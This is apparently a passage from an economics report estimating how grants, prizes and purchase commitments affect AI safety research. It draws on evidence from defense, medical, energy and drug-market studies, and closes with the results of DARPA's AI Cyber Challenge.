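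The extra computing power could also come from capability research. Moving one percentage point from capability to safety delays the end of the period by about three days, giving safety knowledge more time to build up. At the constant share of 14.8 percent, computing power taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than the same amount taken from customers. But the delay also makes customers wait longer for better models, so customers' computing power is usually the better source in the baseline. Capability research becomes the better source if it starts with more than 64 percent of computing power. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, although that includes free users and some safety work.

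In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) says that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. Gan calculates how much this uncertainty matters to a regulator who promises both a monthly limit on risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, no division of computing power can keep both promises, so a moderate error in that value would make the policy impossible.

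### Models in which companies respond to incentives

In both of those papers, the developer follows the regulator's rule. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three developers compete for commercial leadership, and each chooses for itself how much computing power to put into capability research. Each gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. They finish the same period in 18 months, whereas a common rule that maximized their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months.

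This model does include a response to money, because a developer's choice depends on how strongly the commercial prize rewards speed. But Gan fitted that strength so that developers would choose a capability share of 50 percent, which was itself an assumption. When the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of response produces that share. Safety effort stays at 5 percent whatever happens to the prize, so the model cannot show whether a subsidy or reward would increase safety research. Gan tests higher safety shares only by imposing them, as a regulator might by setting a minimum.

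In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), safety spending does respond to profit. The paper considers a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for more safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not capture the full benefit.

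A simplified version of Tsoy's cost formula shows how such a model could produce a market-size elasticity. Let the cost of accidents per sale be *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the amount of safety training data, *b* sets the scale of the cost and β measures how quickly more data reduce it. If total sales are *M* and each unit of data costs the same, the most profitable *n* is proportional to *M*^(1/(1+β)). With β equal to 1, the elasticity is one-half, so doubling sales increases safety data by 41 percent. With β equal to 0.25, the elasticity is 0.8 and the increase is 74 percent.

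Tsoy derives the results algebraically and does not estimate β, which someone could do with experiments on real models. The model also excludes catastrophic risks, and it counts additional training data as safety investment, even though a company might buy much more data without doing any new research.

### From money to researchers

The closest thing to a transferred elasticity is in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy. It covers research on AI hardware and software, but nothing specific to safety. To estimate how much a larger budget speeds up improvements in computer chips, *GATE* multiplies two elasticities. The first, of research labor with respect to money, is 0.35, with no stated source. The second, of progress with respect to research labor, is about 0.4 and is loosely based on work on the chess program Stockfish. Their product is 0.14, so doubling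 the budget makes chips improve about 10 percent faster.

If higher pay absorbs the rest of the money, 0.35 corresponds to a supply elasticity of about 0.54.

An informal essay, *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, is much more optimistic about hiring. It suggests that doubling alignment funding might double the number of trained experts. Adding experts then brings diminishing returns, but adding time does not. According to the essay, doubling the time available, which would also let twice as many people become experts, would increase progress as much as raising annual funding from $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion. Those figures fit a rule in which progress is proportional to time and to the square root of the number of experts. Twice the time with twice the experts gives 2 × √2, or about 2.8 times the progress, and eight times the experts gives √8, which is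 the same.

The next table compares these assumptions. Progress means the speed of hardware improvement in GATE and total alignment progress in the essay.

| Assumptions | Elasticity of researchers to money | Elasticity of progress to researchers | Gain in progress from doubling money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, low | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4% |
| GATE, central | 0.35 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Informal essay | 1 | 0.5 | 41% |
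| GATE, high | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Outside funders' expected commitments for 2026 exceed the $1.6 billion the essay called for, but the number of trained experts is unlikely to have grown eightfold since the essay was published, even with thousands of new fellows. An elasticity of 1 may be reasonable over a decade, but it looks too high for the first few years.

Surveys are another way to estimate this, though the existing questions were not designed for it. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about research areas in AI reliability and security. An area counted as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements. Supply-chain security, for instance, scored high on importance but low on tractability, so it may need much larger sums. The answers can help a funder choose between areas, but they do not show how much additional progress more money would bring. Two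 areas could both count as tractable even if one would benefit ten times as much from the next $10 million.

Models of training programs come closest to measuring research per dollar, because they estimate effects on research rather than on risk. Those built for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, count "quality-adjusted research years", a measure of time spent on research, weighted by the quality of that research. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies them to a prize competition, a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers a fellowship, an undergraduate course, a university group and research stipends, and counts only their benefits to technical safety research. The models are meant to inform funding decisions but not to determine them on their own.

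Such a calculation requires an estimate of how many people would have entered the field anyway. Suppose a course costs $300,000 and six of its students later spend five years each in safety research. If four of the six would have done so without the course, it added 10 research years, at $30,000 each. Counting all six would give 30 research years, at $10,000 each.

The graduates also need salaries, usually from a different funder. If the number of paid positions is fixed, a new graduate may take a job another researcher would have had, and total research may grow little or not at all. Expanding the course may also mean admitting less promising applicants than the first 30 students, so ten times the budget will not necessarily produce ten times as many researchers. Predicting how many it would produce requires a supply elasticity for this field, which nobody appears to have estimated.

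## How much more research would grants produce?

In most of the fields economists have studied closely, public grants led companies to spend more of their own money on research. For AI alignment, any such increase would probably be small compared with the grant, and private spending could fall. The total effect of a grant dollar is the dollar of research it pays for, plus any private spending it adds or minus any it displaces.

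Grants could plausibly either increase or displace the research that companies fund themselves. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, give three reasons to expect an increase, known as crowding in. A grant can pay for a laboratory or for skills that a company then uses in its own projects. It can help a company that has trouble raising money, and its results can give other companies ideas worth pursuing. But if the number of specialists is fixed in the short run, public projects can only hire people whom companies would otherwise have employed. Companies may also accept a grant for work they had planned to pay for themselves.

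### Evidence from defense budgets

Simply comparing industries that receive more and less public money would be misleading, because governments don't choose industries at random. If they favor industries that are already expanding, private research will rise alongside public money even if the money has no effect. If they support struggling industries, the comparison may hide a real effect.

Moretti and colleagues therefore used defense budgets to find changes in public funding that had little to do with an industry's prospects. Wars, elections and terrorist attacks change how much a country spends on defense research, and some industries always get far more of that money than others. When the US defense research budget rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, much more of the increase went to aerospace than to textiles. To predict each industry's public funding, the economists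 multiplied its country's defense research budget by the share that such an industry normally receives, based on US and French data. They then estimated how private research responded the following year to the part of public funding that this prediction explained.

Moretti and colleagues' main dataset covers 26 industries in 26 mostly rich countries from 1987 to 2009. In their 2019 draft, the preferred estimate of the elasticity of private research with respect to public money is 0.43, so 10 percent more public money raises private research by about 4 percent. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.78 for the elasticity. In the version published in 2025, the same 10 percent rise increases private research by 5 to 6 percent. The two versions use largely the same data, so the later estimate does not independently confirm the earlier one.

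One objection is that larger defense budgets may lead companies to expect more military orders and therefore do more research, as aircraft makers may have done after September 11. The economists tested whether military pay and non-research purchases also predicted private research. Neither did, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A second dataset covers about 12,500 French companies from 1980 to 2015. Comparing each company with itself over time gives an elasticity of only 0.12, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. The industry figure may be higher because it also includes research by competitors that learn from the funded company.

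Higher private spending could also mean that companies paid their scientists more for the same work. In the 2019 draft, the elasticity of research jobs with respect to public money was 0.56, similar to that of research spending, and wages rose little. Moretti and colleagues concluded that companies had expanded their research, but the confidence interval for jobs runs from about −0.1 to 1.2. In a 2020 revision, they described the corresponding results for the international data and for French companies as too imprecise for firm conclusions, though results for French industries still pointed toward more jobs. Skilled AI researchers may be harder to find at short notice, in which case higher pay would absorb more of the money.

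All these estimates concern public money that companies spent on research. When the economists added public funding for universities and government laboratories to their analysis, they found that it had no significant effect on private research. This matters for alignment because many alignment grants go to nonprofits and universities.

### Converting an elasticity into dollars

A funder usually wants to know how many private dollars a public dollar brings in, which an elasticity alone does not reveal. Let *R* be private research spending, *S* public research spending and ε the elasticity. By definition,

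ε = (Δ*R*/*R*) ÷ (Δ*S*/*S*)

Rearranging gives

Δ*R*/Δ*S* = ε × *R*/*S*

The private money added by a public dollar equals the elasticity times the ratio of private to public spending.

For example, in 2002 the US government paid for $4,306 million of the aerospace industry's research, including $3,026 million for defense, and companies paid for $5,349 million. Without the defense money, public funding would have been 70 percent lower. Multiplying 70 percent by the 2019 elasticity gives a 30 percent fall in private research, so the defense money added $1,632 million of private research, or 54 cents per dollar.

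This calculation treats a very large change as a small one. If the elasticity stayed constant and the percentages compounded, removing the defense money would reduce private research by 41 percent, and each defense dollar would have added about 72 cents.

| Setting | Elasticity | Private dollars per public dollar | Private money added by one more public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across countries and industries, 2019 draft | 0.43 | About 11.5 (implied) | $5 |
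| US aerospace, 2002 | 0.43 | 1.24 | $0.54 |
| French companies | 0.12 | About 7 (implied) | €0.85 |

The first two rows use the same elasticity, but the first multiplier is more than nine times as large as the second, only because its ratio of private to public spending is higher. Anyone who applies the $5 figure to a new field is assuming that the field's companies spend about 11.5 times as much as its public funders.

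### Medical grants and company patents

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) estimated how grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) affected patents held by private companies. The NIH funds mostly basic research, and much of the benefit to companies comes through published results.

The economists divided medical research into areas, each combining a disease, a scientific approach and a year. Committees of specialists in each approach score the applications. Each NIH institute, which usually covers a group of diseases, then funds its applications in order of rank until its money runs out. Near the cutoff, luck largely determines which applications succeed. The economists looked at the 25 applications on each side of every institute's cutoff and assumed that, on average, half of those from any research area would succeed.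 If more than half of an area's applications in this group succeeded, the area had received a windfall.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, an elasticity of 0.44. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in patents runs from about zero to 5.3. The count includes every company patent on related subjects, even if it does not cite NIH-funded work, so it would not have risen if companies had cut their own research by as much as the grants added. The effect on this count was also slightly larger than the effect on patents that did cite funded work, so there was no sign of substantial crowding out.

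The 0.44 is almost identical to the defense elasticity, but it measures patents instead of private spending, so putting it into the dollar formula would be a mistake.

Much of the benefit also went to diseases other than the one the grant was for. The extra $10 million produced an estimated 1.4 patents for the intended disease and 2.2 for others. (These are separate estimates, so they do not add up to 2.7.) A treatment for another disease is still valuable, but this kind of spillover could be a problem when the goal is to shift research toward alignment. If an alignment grant leads to methods that companies use mainly to make their products more capable, total research rises but alignment's share may not.

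These effects can take a long time to appear. Twenty years after being approved, fewer than 5 percent of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug. AI researchers usually work much faster than drug developers, but we can infer little from the NIH estimate about what a grant would achieve within three years. The estimate also covers only unexpected money for applications that scientists had already written. It leaves out people who enter a field because they know funding is coming, which is one of the main effects alignment funders hope for.

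### Small companies and energy technology

Grants to small companies have had some of the clearest effects on private investment. Under the US Small Business Innovation Research program, federal agencies set aside part of their research budgets for small firms. A typical first award was $150,000 for early testing, and winners could then apply for about $1 million to build a demonstration, according to a presentation published by the National Academies.

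Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied the Department of Energy's version of the program using data from 1995 to 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, so Howell could compare companies just above the cutoff with similar ones just below it. In an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) reported that a first award raised the chance of later venture capital investment from 10 to 19 percent. Winners also had more patents and higher revenue, and the effects were stronger for companies that were short of money. Howell thought it unlikely that the award worked mainly by signaling a company's quality to investors.

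The larger second awards did much less. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* reports that Howell found no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patenting. Nearly 40 percent of companies with a first award never applied for a second, and there were signs that the weaker companies were the ones that applied.

Suppose each venture capital investment is worth $2 million. A 9-percentage-point increase in the chance of receiving one is then worth $180,000, or $1.20 for each dollar of a $150,000 award. If a program spends only a fifth of its budget on first awards and the rest has no effect on private investment, the average falls to 24 cents per dollar. Even that may overstate the added research, because companies also spend venture capital on sales and management. Some investors may also have backed a company that won an award instead of one that lost. Comparing winners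 with losers would make this switch look like a gain, although total investment had not changed.

Studies of grant winners leave out a further benefit, which is patents by other companies. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) describes work with Lanahan on the same energy program, published in 2022. Some states give winners a bonus worth 25 to 100 percent of the federal award, so equally successful companies in different states receive different amounts. Myers and Lanahan used these differences to estimate how research money for a technology affects patents in that technology and in related ones. The estimate is valid only if companies in the states with bonuses are no more productive than others. They found large spillovers to companies that had received no award, and concluded that citations are a very misleading guide to where those spillovers go. A funder that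 counted only its own grantees' work could therefore underestimate its program's effect.

Not every study of grants to companies has found benefits. The National Academies presentation also describes a study by Wallsten (2000) that compared 367 companies that won small-business awards with 90 rejected applicants from 1990 to 1992. Wallsten found no measurable effect on employment and concluded that the awards had crowded out private research. The group of rejected companies was small, and the study did not use Howell's cutoff design. But Santoleri, in *The effects of R&D grants*, notes that more rigorous recent studies have also had mixed results.

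### Open and narrow calls

How a funder words its call for proposals can matter as much as the amount of money. The US Air Force used to ask small companies for specific products, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018, it added open competitions in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Both kinds of competition ran at the same time and used the same scoring process.

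*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares companies just above and below the cutoff in each kind of competition. Its main sample has 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the small-business program.

| | Open call | Narrow call |
|---|---|---|
| Size of first award | About $50,000 | About $150,000 |
| Chance of a later defense contract outside the program | Up 11 percentage points | No significant effect |
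| Chance of later venture capital | Up about 12 points | No significant effect |
| Chance of a later patent | Up 9 points | No positive effect |
| Chance of further awards from the same program | No effect | Higher, though the evidence is weak |

Open calls attracted younger companies and more companies from places such as Silicon Valley, which might have explained the calls' success. Howell and colleagues tested this on 507 companies that applied first to a narrow call and later to an open one. Winning an open award still raised these companies' chances of a defense contract and of an original patent, but the effect on venture capital was no longer clear. Among the narrow calls, the less specific ones also increased patenting more. Openness itself therefore seems to have helped, at least with new inventions.

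The Department of Energy's calls were closer to the open kind, since they typically invited ideas for a whole part of the energy sector. In 2019, about half of its winners had not won in the previous three years, compared with about a quarter at the Department of Defense. These differences may explain why the Department of Energy's grants did better than the Air Force's narrow ones.

A fully open call for AI projects would attract a lot of capability research, but a call for one particular tool might repeat the poor results of the Air Force's narrow calls. The Air Force's open calls suggest a compromise, because they let companies choose the technology but required them to find a possible military use for it. A funder of defensive tools could likewise specify who the tool must protect, such as hospitals or the maintainers of open-source software, and let applicants choose the method.

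The Air Force results also depended on the award being a route to a very large customer, which let winners show investors evidence of demand. Few buyers of alignment research have a comparable budget, and a grant program without such a customer would likely attract less private investment.

### Applying the conversion to AI

Using the dollar formula for AI requires a decision about which private spending to count. Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on AI research of all kinds, a round number chosen for illustration. Outside funders expected to give about $1.8 billion for AI safety in 2026. Most of them are philanthropic, so the calculation also assumes that their grants affect companies in the same way as government money. With an elasticity of 0.5, another grant dollar would bring in

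0.5 × $100 billion/$1.8 billion ≈ $28

of private money. This is absurd, as recent funding growth makes clear. The total for 2025 was about $550 million, so with a constant elasticity of 0.5, the increase in 2026 alone should have raised private AI research by 81 percent, whatever its initial size. AI companies expand their research mainly because they expect to make money from it, and a grant for interpretability gives them almost no reason to train larger models.

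The calculation fails partly because it relates grants in one field to private spending in another, whereas in aerospace public and private money paid for closely related work. Nearly all of the $100 billion would be capability research, so even if the $28 were real, it would mostly fund capability research rather than alignment.

The other problem is the formula itself. A constant elasticity means that private research follows

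*R* = *A* × *S*^ε

where *A* is a constant. If *S* is zero, *R* is zero as well, so the formula implies that companies would do no AI research at all without safety grants. As *S* gets closer to zero, the private money attributed to each additional public dollar grows without limit. The formula can be a reasonable approximation where public money pays for a large part of the work, as in aerospace, where its share was 45 percent. In this example, safety grants are less than 2 percent of the total.

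The comparison is more sensible if it counts only private safety research, but this also requires assumed figures. Olson estimates that four companies have 373 safety staff. If each cost $1 million a year, the total would be about $0.4 billion a year, excluding most of the computing power. The table uses a low value of $0.5 billion and a high value of $2 billion.

| Private spending counted | Assumed amount per year | Private money per grant dollar, elasticity 0.12 | Private money per grant dollar, elasticity 0.5 |
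|---|---|---|---|
| All AI research | $100 billion | $6.67 | $27.78 |
| Safety research, high | $2 billion | $0.13 | $0.56 |
| Safety research, low | $0.5 billion | $0.03 | $0.14 |

The result for safety research is between 3 and 56 cents, and the top of that range is close to the aerospace figure. But this version can also fail if the public side is defined too narrowly. If government programs spent $50 million a year and the analyst ignored philanthropy, the high value for private safety spending would give a multiplier of $20. The $1.8 billion probably makes the multipliers too small, because it includes money for later years and for work other than research.

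### A range for alignment and for defensive tools

No one appears to have measured how AI companies change their own safety spending when outside grants increase. The ranges below are judgments based on the evidence from other fields.

For alignment, a grant dollar could plausibly displace up to 30 cents of private money or bring in up to 50 cents. The 50-cent limit is close to the aerospace figure and to the highest result for safety research in the table. A higher limit would be hard to defend, because the defense elasticities are based on funding that companies received, and public funding for universities and government laboratories had no clear effect on private research. Large AI companies also have little trouble raising money, which removes one of the main reasons a grant would bring in private money.

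The lower limit of the estimate allows for grants going to work that companies would have paid for anyway, such as better training on human feedback. If 40 percent of a program's money went to such work, and companies cut their own spending by 75 cents for each of those dollars, they would spend an average of 30 cents less for every dollar the program granted. Companies might also build fewer safety tests of their own if nonprofits provided good ones for free.

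The UK's Alignment Project shows how hard it is to identify crowding in. OpenAI's contribution is roughly a quarter of what the other partners gave. The program added that full amount to alignment research only if OpenAI would otherwise have spent the money on something else, such as new products.

For defensive tools, a wider range is reasonable, from 50 cents displaced to $1 brought in for each grant dollar. Small security companies can be short of money, like the energy companies that benefited most from first awards, and they can sell what they develop. The French figure of €0.85 is also relevant, since software and data was the second-largest industry in that sample, but the estimate relies on changes in defense funding, and only 115 of those software and data companies ever received defense money. Having a commercial market also makes displacement more likely. If two-thirds of a program's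 money paid for products that companies were about to develop anyway, and the companies cut their own spending by 75 cents for each of those dollars, the program would displace an average of 50 cents per grant dollar.

| | Private money per grant dollar | Total research spending per grant dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | −$0.30 to +$0.50 | $0.70 to $1.50 |
| Defensive tools | −$0.50 to +$1.00 | $0.50 to $2.00 |

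For alignment, a reasonable starting assumption is that a dollar of grants adds about a dollar of research spending. The choice of recipients matters more for defensive tools. Small first awards to new companies, made through calls for proposals that leave the method open, are more likely to fall in the upper part of the range, while large follow-on awards to established suppliers are more likely to fall in the lower part.

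## How much could prizes and guaranteed buyers add?

Unlike grants, prizes and purchase commitments pay only if the research succeeds. The best evidence on how researchers respond to such rewards comes from medicine, where a 1 percent larger expected market has probably led to 0.25 to 1.5 percent more new drugs in the long run. The response may be similar for security tools, because they have paying customers. Alignment research has few buyers, so the effect of a reward would depend mostly on whether its sponsor could write a good test of success.

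### An aging population and new drugs

To estimate how strongly large markets attract new drugs, Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), used changes in demand that had nothing to do with scientific progress, because good new drugs also create large markets. Economists who studied grants used defense budgets in a similar way. Acemoglu and Linn divided drugs into 33 categories and estimated how much people of each age spent on each category. As the baby boomers aged, the potential market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use. They compared these shifts with US drug approvals from 1970 to 2000.

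A 1 percent larger potential market led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 6.1 percent). Potential market size counts only changes in the number and income of likely users. In separate data on drug use, the actual market grew by about 4 percent for every 1 percent of potential growth, so a 1 percent larger actual market corresponds to about 1 percent more new drugs.

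These figures measure redirection in the strict sense, meaning how drug companies divide their research among diseases. They are much less informative about total research, because the main estimates remove any rise or fall that all categories share in a given period. When Acemoglu and Linn left those shared changes in, the elasticity with respect to potential market size fell from 3.8 to 0.22. The larger number does not measure how much a whole industry's research would grow, and 0.22 is not a reliable estimate of that either, because other things that changed over the 30 years account for at least part of the difference.

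### Vaccines and Medicare coverage

Government policy can also change a market suddenly. In a 2004 article, *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein studied three US policies that made vaccines more profitable. One protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits, another recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and the third added flu shot coverage to Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled people. None was meant to encourage research. Finkelstein compared the vaccines they affected with vaccines against 26 other diseases.

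Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added another 1.2 to 1.3 a year. The increase began after about a year and lasted until the data ended in 1999, so companies were not just starting planned trials early. Approvals of new vaccines also rose, but only after a policy had been in place for at least seven years.

Finkelstein converted this response into dollars, which makes it easier to compare with a grant. The hepatitis B policy raised expected sales by $518 million a year and the flu policy by $98 million, an average of $308 million. Each trial cost about $16.2 million, so the 1.2 extra trials a year cost about $19 million. Companies therefore spent about 6 cents more on trials for each extra dollar of expected sales.

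Finkelstein found no clear increase in earlier-stage research, as measured by animal studies and patent applications, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizable one. Much of the new work also had limited value to the public. For most of the affected diseases, Finkelstein estimated that companies were competing for each other's sales.

A much larger change came in 2003, when Congress voted to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare from 2006. *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* (Blume-Kohout and Sood, 2008) compared types of drugs that older people use heavily with types they rarely use. The published version followed 49 types from 1998 to 2010. According to *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025), this version found that 26 percent more drugs than expected entered first-stage human trials in 2004 and 2005, and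 51 percent more from 2008 to 2010. The corresponding elasticities of 2.4 and 4.7 both imply that the law enlarged the market by about 11 percent. For drugs that reached the market, the elasticity was 2.8.

Some of this was again a shift of research from some types of drugs to others. In an earlier version of their paper, Blume-Kohout and Sood found that companies' total research spending hardly grew from 2003 to 2005 after adjusting for inflation. Late-stage trials fell for types of drugs with few Medicare patients. The law had less effect on cancer and lung drugs, many of which Medicare already covered, which makes it more likely that the law caused the changes in other types of drugs.

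Two other studies looked at what kind of research the Medicare law encouraged. *Market Size and Research* reports no causal effect on biomedical science in the decade after the coverage began. *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* finds more new biotechnology products for diseases of old age, mainly those that already had several treatments, but no increase in products for rare diseases. Extra sales seem to have drawn companies toward work close to the market, where they could already see how to make a product.

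### Why the estimates differ so much

*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) gives the lowest of the main estimates. The study used sales data from 14 countries between 1997 and 2007. It predicted each market's size from population, deaths from related diseases and national income, then counted new active ingredients. Its preferred elasticity of new ingredients to market size is 0.23, and one more drug required an average of $2.5 billion in additional revenue.

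| Study | What changed the market | What responded | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Aging of the US population | New drugs, excluding generics | About 4 (potential market), about 1 (actual market) |
| Finkelstein | Three US vaccine policies | New vaccine trials | Not given; 6 cents of trials per dollar of sales |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood, published version | Medicare drug coverage | First-stage trials | 2.4 to 4.7 |
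| Blume-Kohout and Sood, published version | Medicare drug coverage | New drugs | 2.8 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Population, deaths and income in 14 countries | New active ingredients | 0.23 |

The estimates differ partly because the studies define a market differently. Filson and colleagues calculate that Acemoglu and Linn's result falls to between 1 and 1.5 when converted from potential to actual sales. Dubois and colleagues used worldwide sales, about 40 percent of which were in the United States, where drug companies earn higher profits. If only US sales influenced research, the US elasticity would be 0.23 divided by 0.4, or 0.58.

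The Medicare results cover only the first few years, when Filson and colleagues expect the response to be larger than in later years. When a market grows, many companies start projects, then start fewer once they realize the projects will compete with each other. In a 2012 simulation by Filson, removing price controls everywhere almost tripled the number of research programs at first, but the increase later settled at about 50 percent.

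The studies also count different things. A company can start a trial quickly, but many trials fail, and the extra ones may fail more often. Dubois and colleagues suggest that each additional drug may cost more than the last, because companies develop the easiest ideas first. If every drug cost the same to develop and companies kept entering a market until profits ran out, 10 percent more revenue would support 10 percent more drugs. An elasticity of 0.23 means it brings only about 2.3 percent more, which implies that the cost per drug rises as the market grows. Research spending could therefore increase much more than the number of new drugs.

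An elasticity can also depend on the size of the change. Filson and colleagues review a model of US price cuts in which the revenue elasticity was about 0.6 for small cuts and 1.4 for cuts of 40 to 50 percent, because a large enough cut makes nearly every project unprofitable.

After allowing for these differences, Filson and colleagues consider 0.25 to 1.5 a reasonable range for the long-run effect of US revenue. They found weaknesses in every study. Their research center gets some of its money from the drug industry, according to the paper's abstract page, and the industry benefits if people believe that lower prices mean fewer drugs. Still, the range is lower than the headline results of two of the four main studies.

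### What happened when US law lowered drug prices

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered a test in the opposite direction by letting Medicare negotiate lower prices for some drugs, but the first results seem to conflict.

*The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development*, a study by the National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), which drug companies fund, counted trials of drugs already on the market. Companies started an average of 135.8 such trials a month before the law and 83.6 after it, a fall of 38 percent. The fall was 47 percent for conventional pills and similar drugs, which become subject to negotiation after nine years, and 33 percent for biologic drugs, which have 13 years. That difference fits the law's incentives. NPC's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026) found no similar decline in government-funded trials. This makes a general problem with running trials a less likely explanation,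 but other changes that affected only companies could also have contributed.

Frank and Graham (2025), in *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act’s prescription drug provisions*, examined large drug companies' total research spending through 2024. After the law, each additional percentage point of sales from Medicare was associated with about 0.7 percent more research spending. If the law had discouraged research, companies that depended heavily on Medicare should have cut back relative to the others. Research as a share of revenue also rose slightly more at these companies, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The study received funding from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports lower drug prices.

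Both results could be right. Companies may have moved money from existing drugs, which would soon face negotiation, to new ones, which would not face it for years. Frank and Graham also point out that the law limited what patients pay out of pocket, so some companies may expect to sell more.

The law is a weak test of the elasticities because it has so far had little effect on revenue. The negotiated drugs bring in only about 10 percent of their makers' revenue, according to a Bentley University study described by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). If negotiation lowered revenue from those drugs by, say, 30 percent, total revenue would fall by 3 percent, and an elasticity of 0.25 to 1.5 would imply 0.75 to 4.5 percent fewer new drugs. Such a small change would be very hard to detect this early, since the first negotiated prices took effect only in 2026. Companies may also have responded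 to fears of further price cuts. INET's *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact on Pharmaceutical Innovation* notes that earlier models of the law had different funders and methods, and that their predictions diverged widely.

### How a purchase commitment creates a market

Some useful products have too small a market to repay their research. A company might also worry that once it has paid for the research, governments will push the price down to near the cost of production. An advance purchase commitment deals with both problems. Sponsors set aside money, publish a specification and a price, and sign a contract that stops them from lowering the price later. If nobody makes the product, the sponsors keep their money.

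The best-known example involves vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a fund for these vaccines. Companies that took part agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The fund paid them another $3.50 for each early dose.

Each company's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million of the targeted 200 million doses a year could collect 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, this would subsidize about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million the company had to supply over ten years. The extra money helped pay for factories, and the price limit kept the vaccine affordable after the subsidy ran out.

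Companies delivered the vaccines, but the commitment probably caused little of the research behind them. The first two suppliers, GSK and Pfizer, were already far along in developing their vaccines when donors announced the plan in 2007, and both could sell them in rich countries. The sociologist Donald Light and other critics argued that the money went to large companies for products they had already developed.

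The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder defended the program in a 2020 article, *Advance Market Commitments*. They explained that donors had deliberately chosen a vaccine that was nearly ready, so the main task was to get companies to build enough capacity. Vaccination in poor countries caught up with the global rate about five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This is some evidence that the commitment sped up delivery, although the two vaccines differed in other ways.

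The strongest evidence that the program led to additional research is a third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, which became available to the program about a decade after it began and cost around $2 a dose. But philanthropic funders also supported its development, so we can't attribute it entirely to the purchase commitment. No one appears to have estimated a market-size elasticity from the program. A commitment to buy a product that is still far from ready would better test how much research such commitments can cause.

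### Prizes for agriculture, exhibitions and software security

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) is the most relevant historical study of prizes. It covers competitions, mostly for farm machinery, that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Prizes attracted many more entries and were followed by better patents in the same technologies.

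The effect on patents was especially clear when the society chose prize categories by a fixed rotation, as it did for part of the period. This suggests that the society was not simply offering prizes in fields where inventors were already making progress. Brunt and colleagues also concluded that inventors had not merely moved over from other work. Medals mattered more than cash. A medal probably helped a manufacturer sell machines to farmers, much as the small Air Force awards opened a route to a large customer.

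In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (2013), Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas studied medals awarded at the 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London. After the exhibition, US patenting rose 40 percent more in technologies that had won a prize than in exhibited technologies that had not. Judges gave the medals to finished inventions, so they were not inducement prizes. The result suggests that publicity can draw later inventors to a technology, even if the reward is small. This assumes that the winning technologies were not already more promising, although the study took differences in quality into account.

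A recent example much closer to AI security is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final, which ended in August 2025. DARPA had planted flaws in widely used open-source software, so it could score the systems objectively.

| AI Cyber Challenge | Result |
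|---|---|
| Prizes in the final | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |
| Total prize money, including earlier stages | $29.5 million |
| Planted flaws found in the final | 54 |
| Planted flaws repaired in the final | 43 |
| Real, previously unknown flaws found | 18 |
| Repairs supplied for real flaws | 11 |
| Average cost per task | About $152 |

The $152 is the cost of running a system, not of developing it. Dividing the total prize money by the 18 real flaws gives about $1.6 million per flaw, but this overstates the cost because the finalists had to release their systems as open-source software, which other people can use to find many more flaws.

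DARPA's results do not show how much of this work would have happened without the prize. Some teams came from companies and universities that already did similar research, and the commercial AI models they used improved a lot during the two years. A comparison with security researchers who did not take part might help separate the effect of the prize from that of better models. But combining existing methods into a system that runs by itself takes a lot of extra work, and the competition gave teams a reason to do it.

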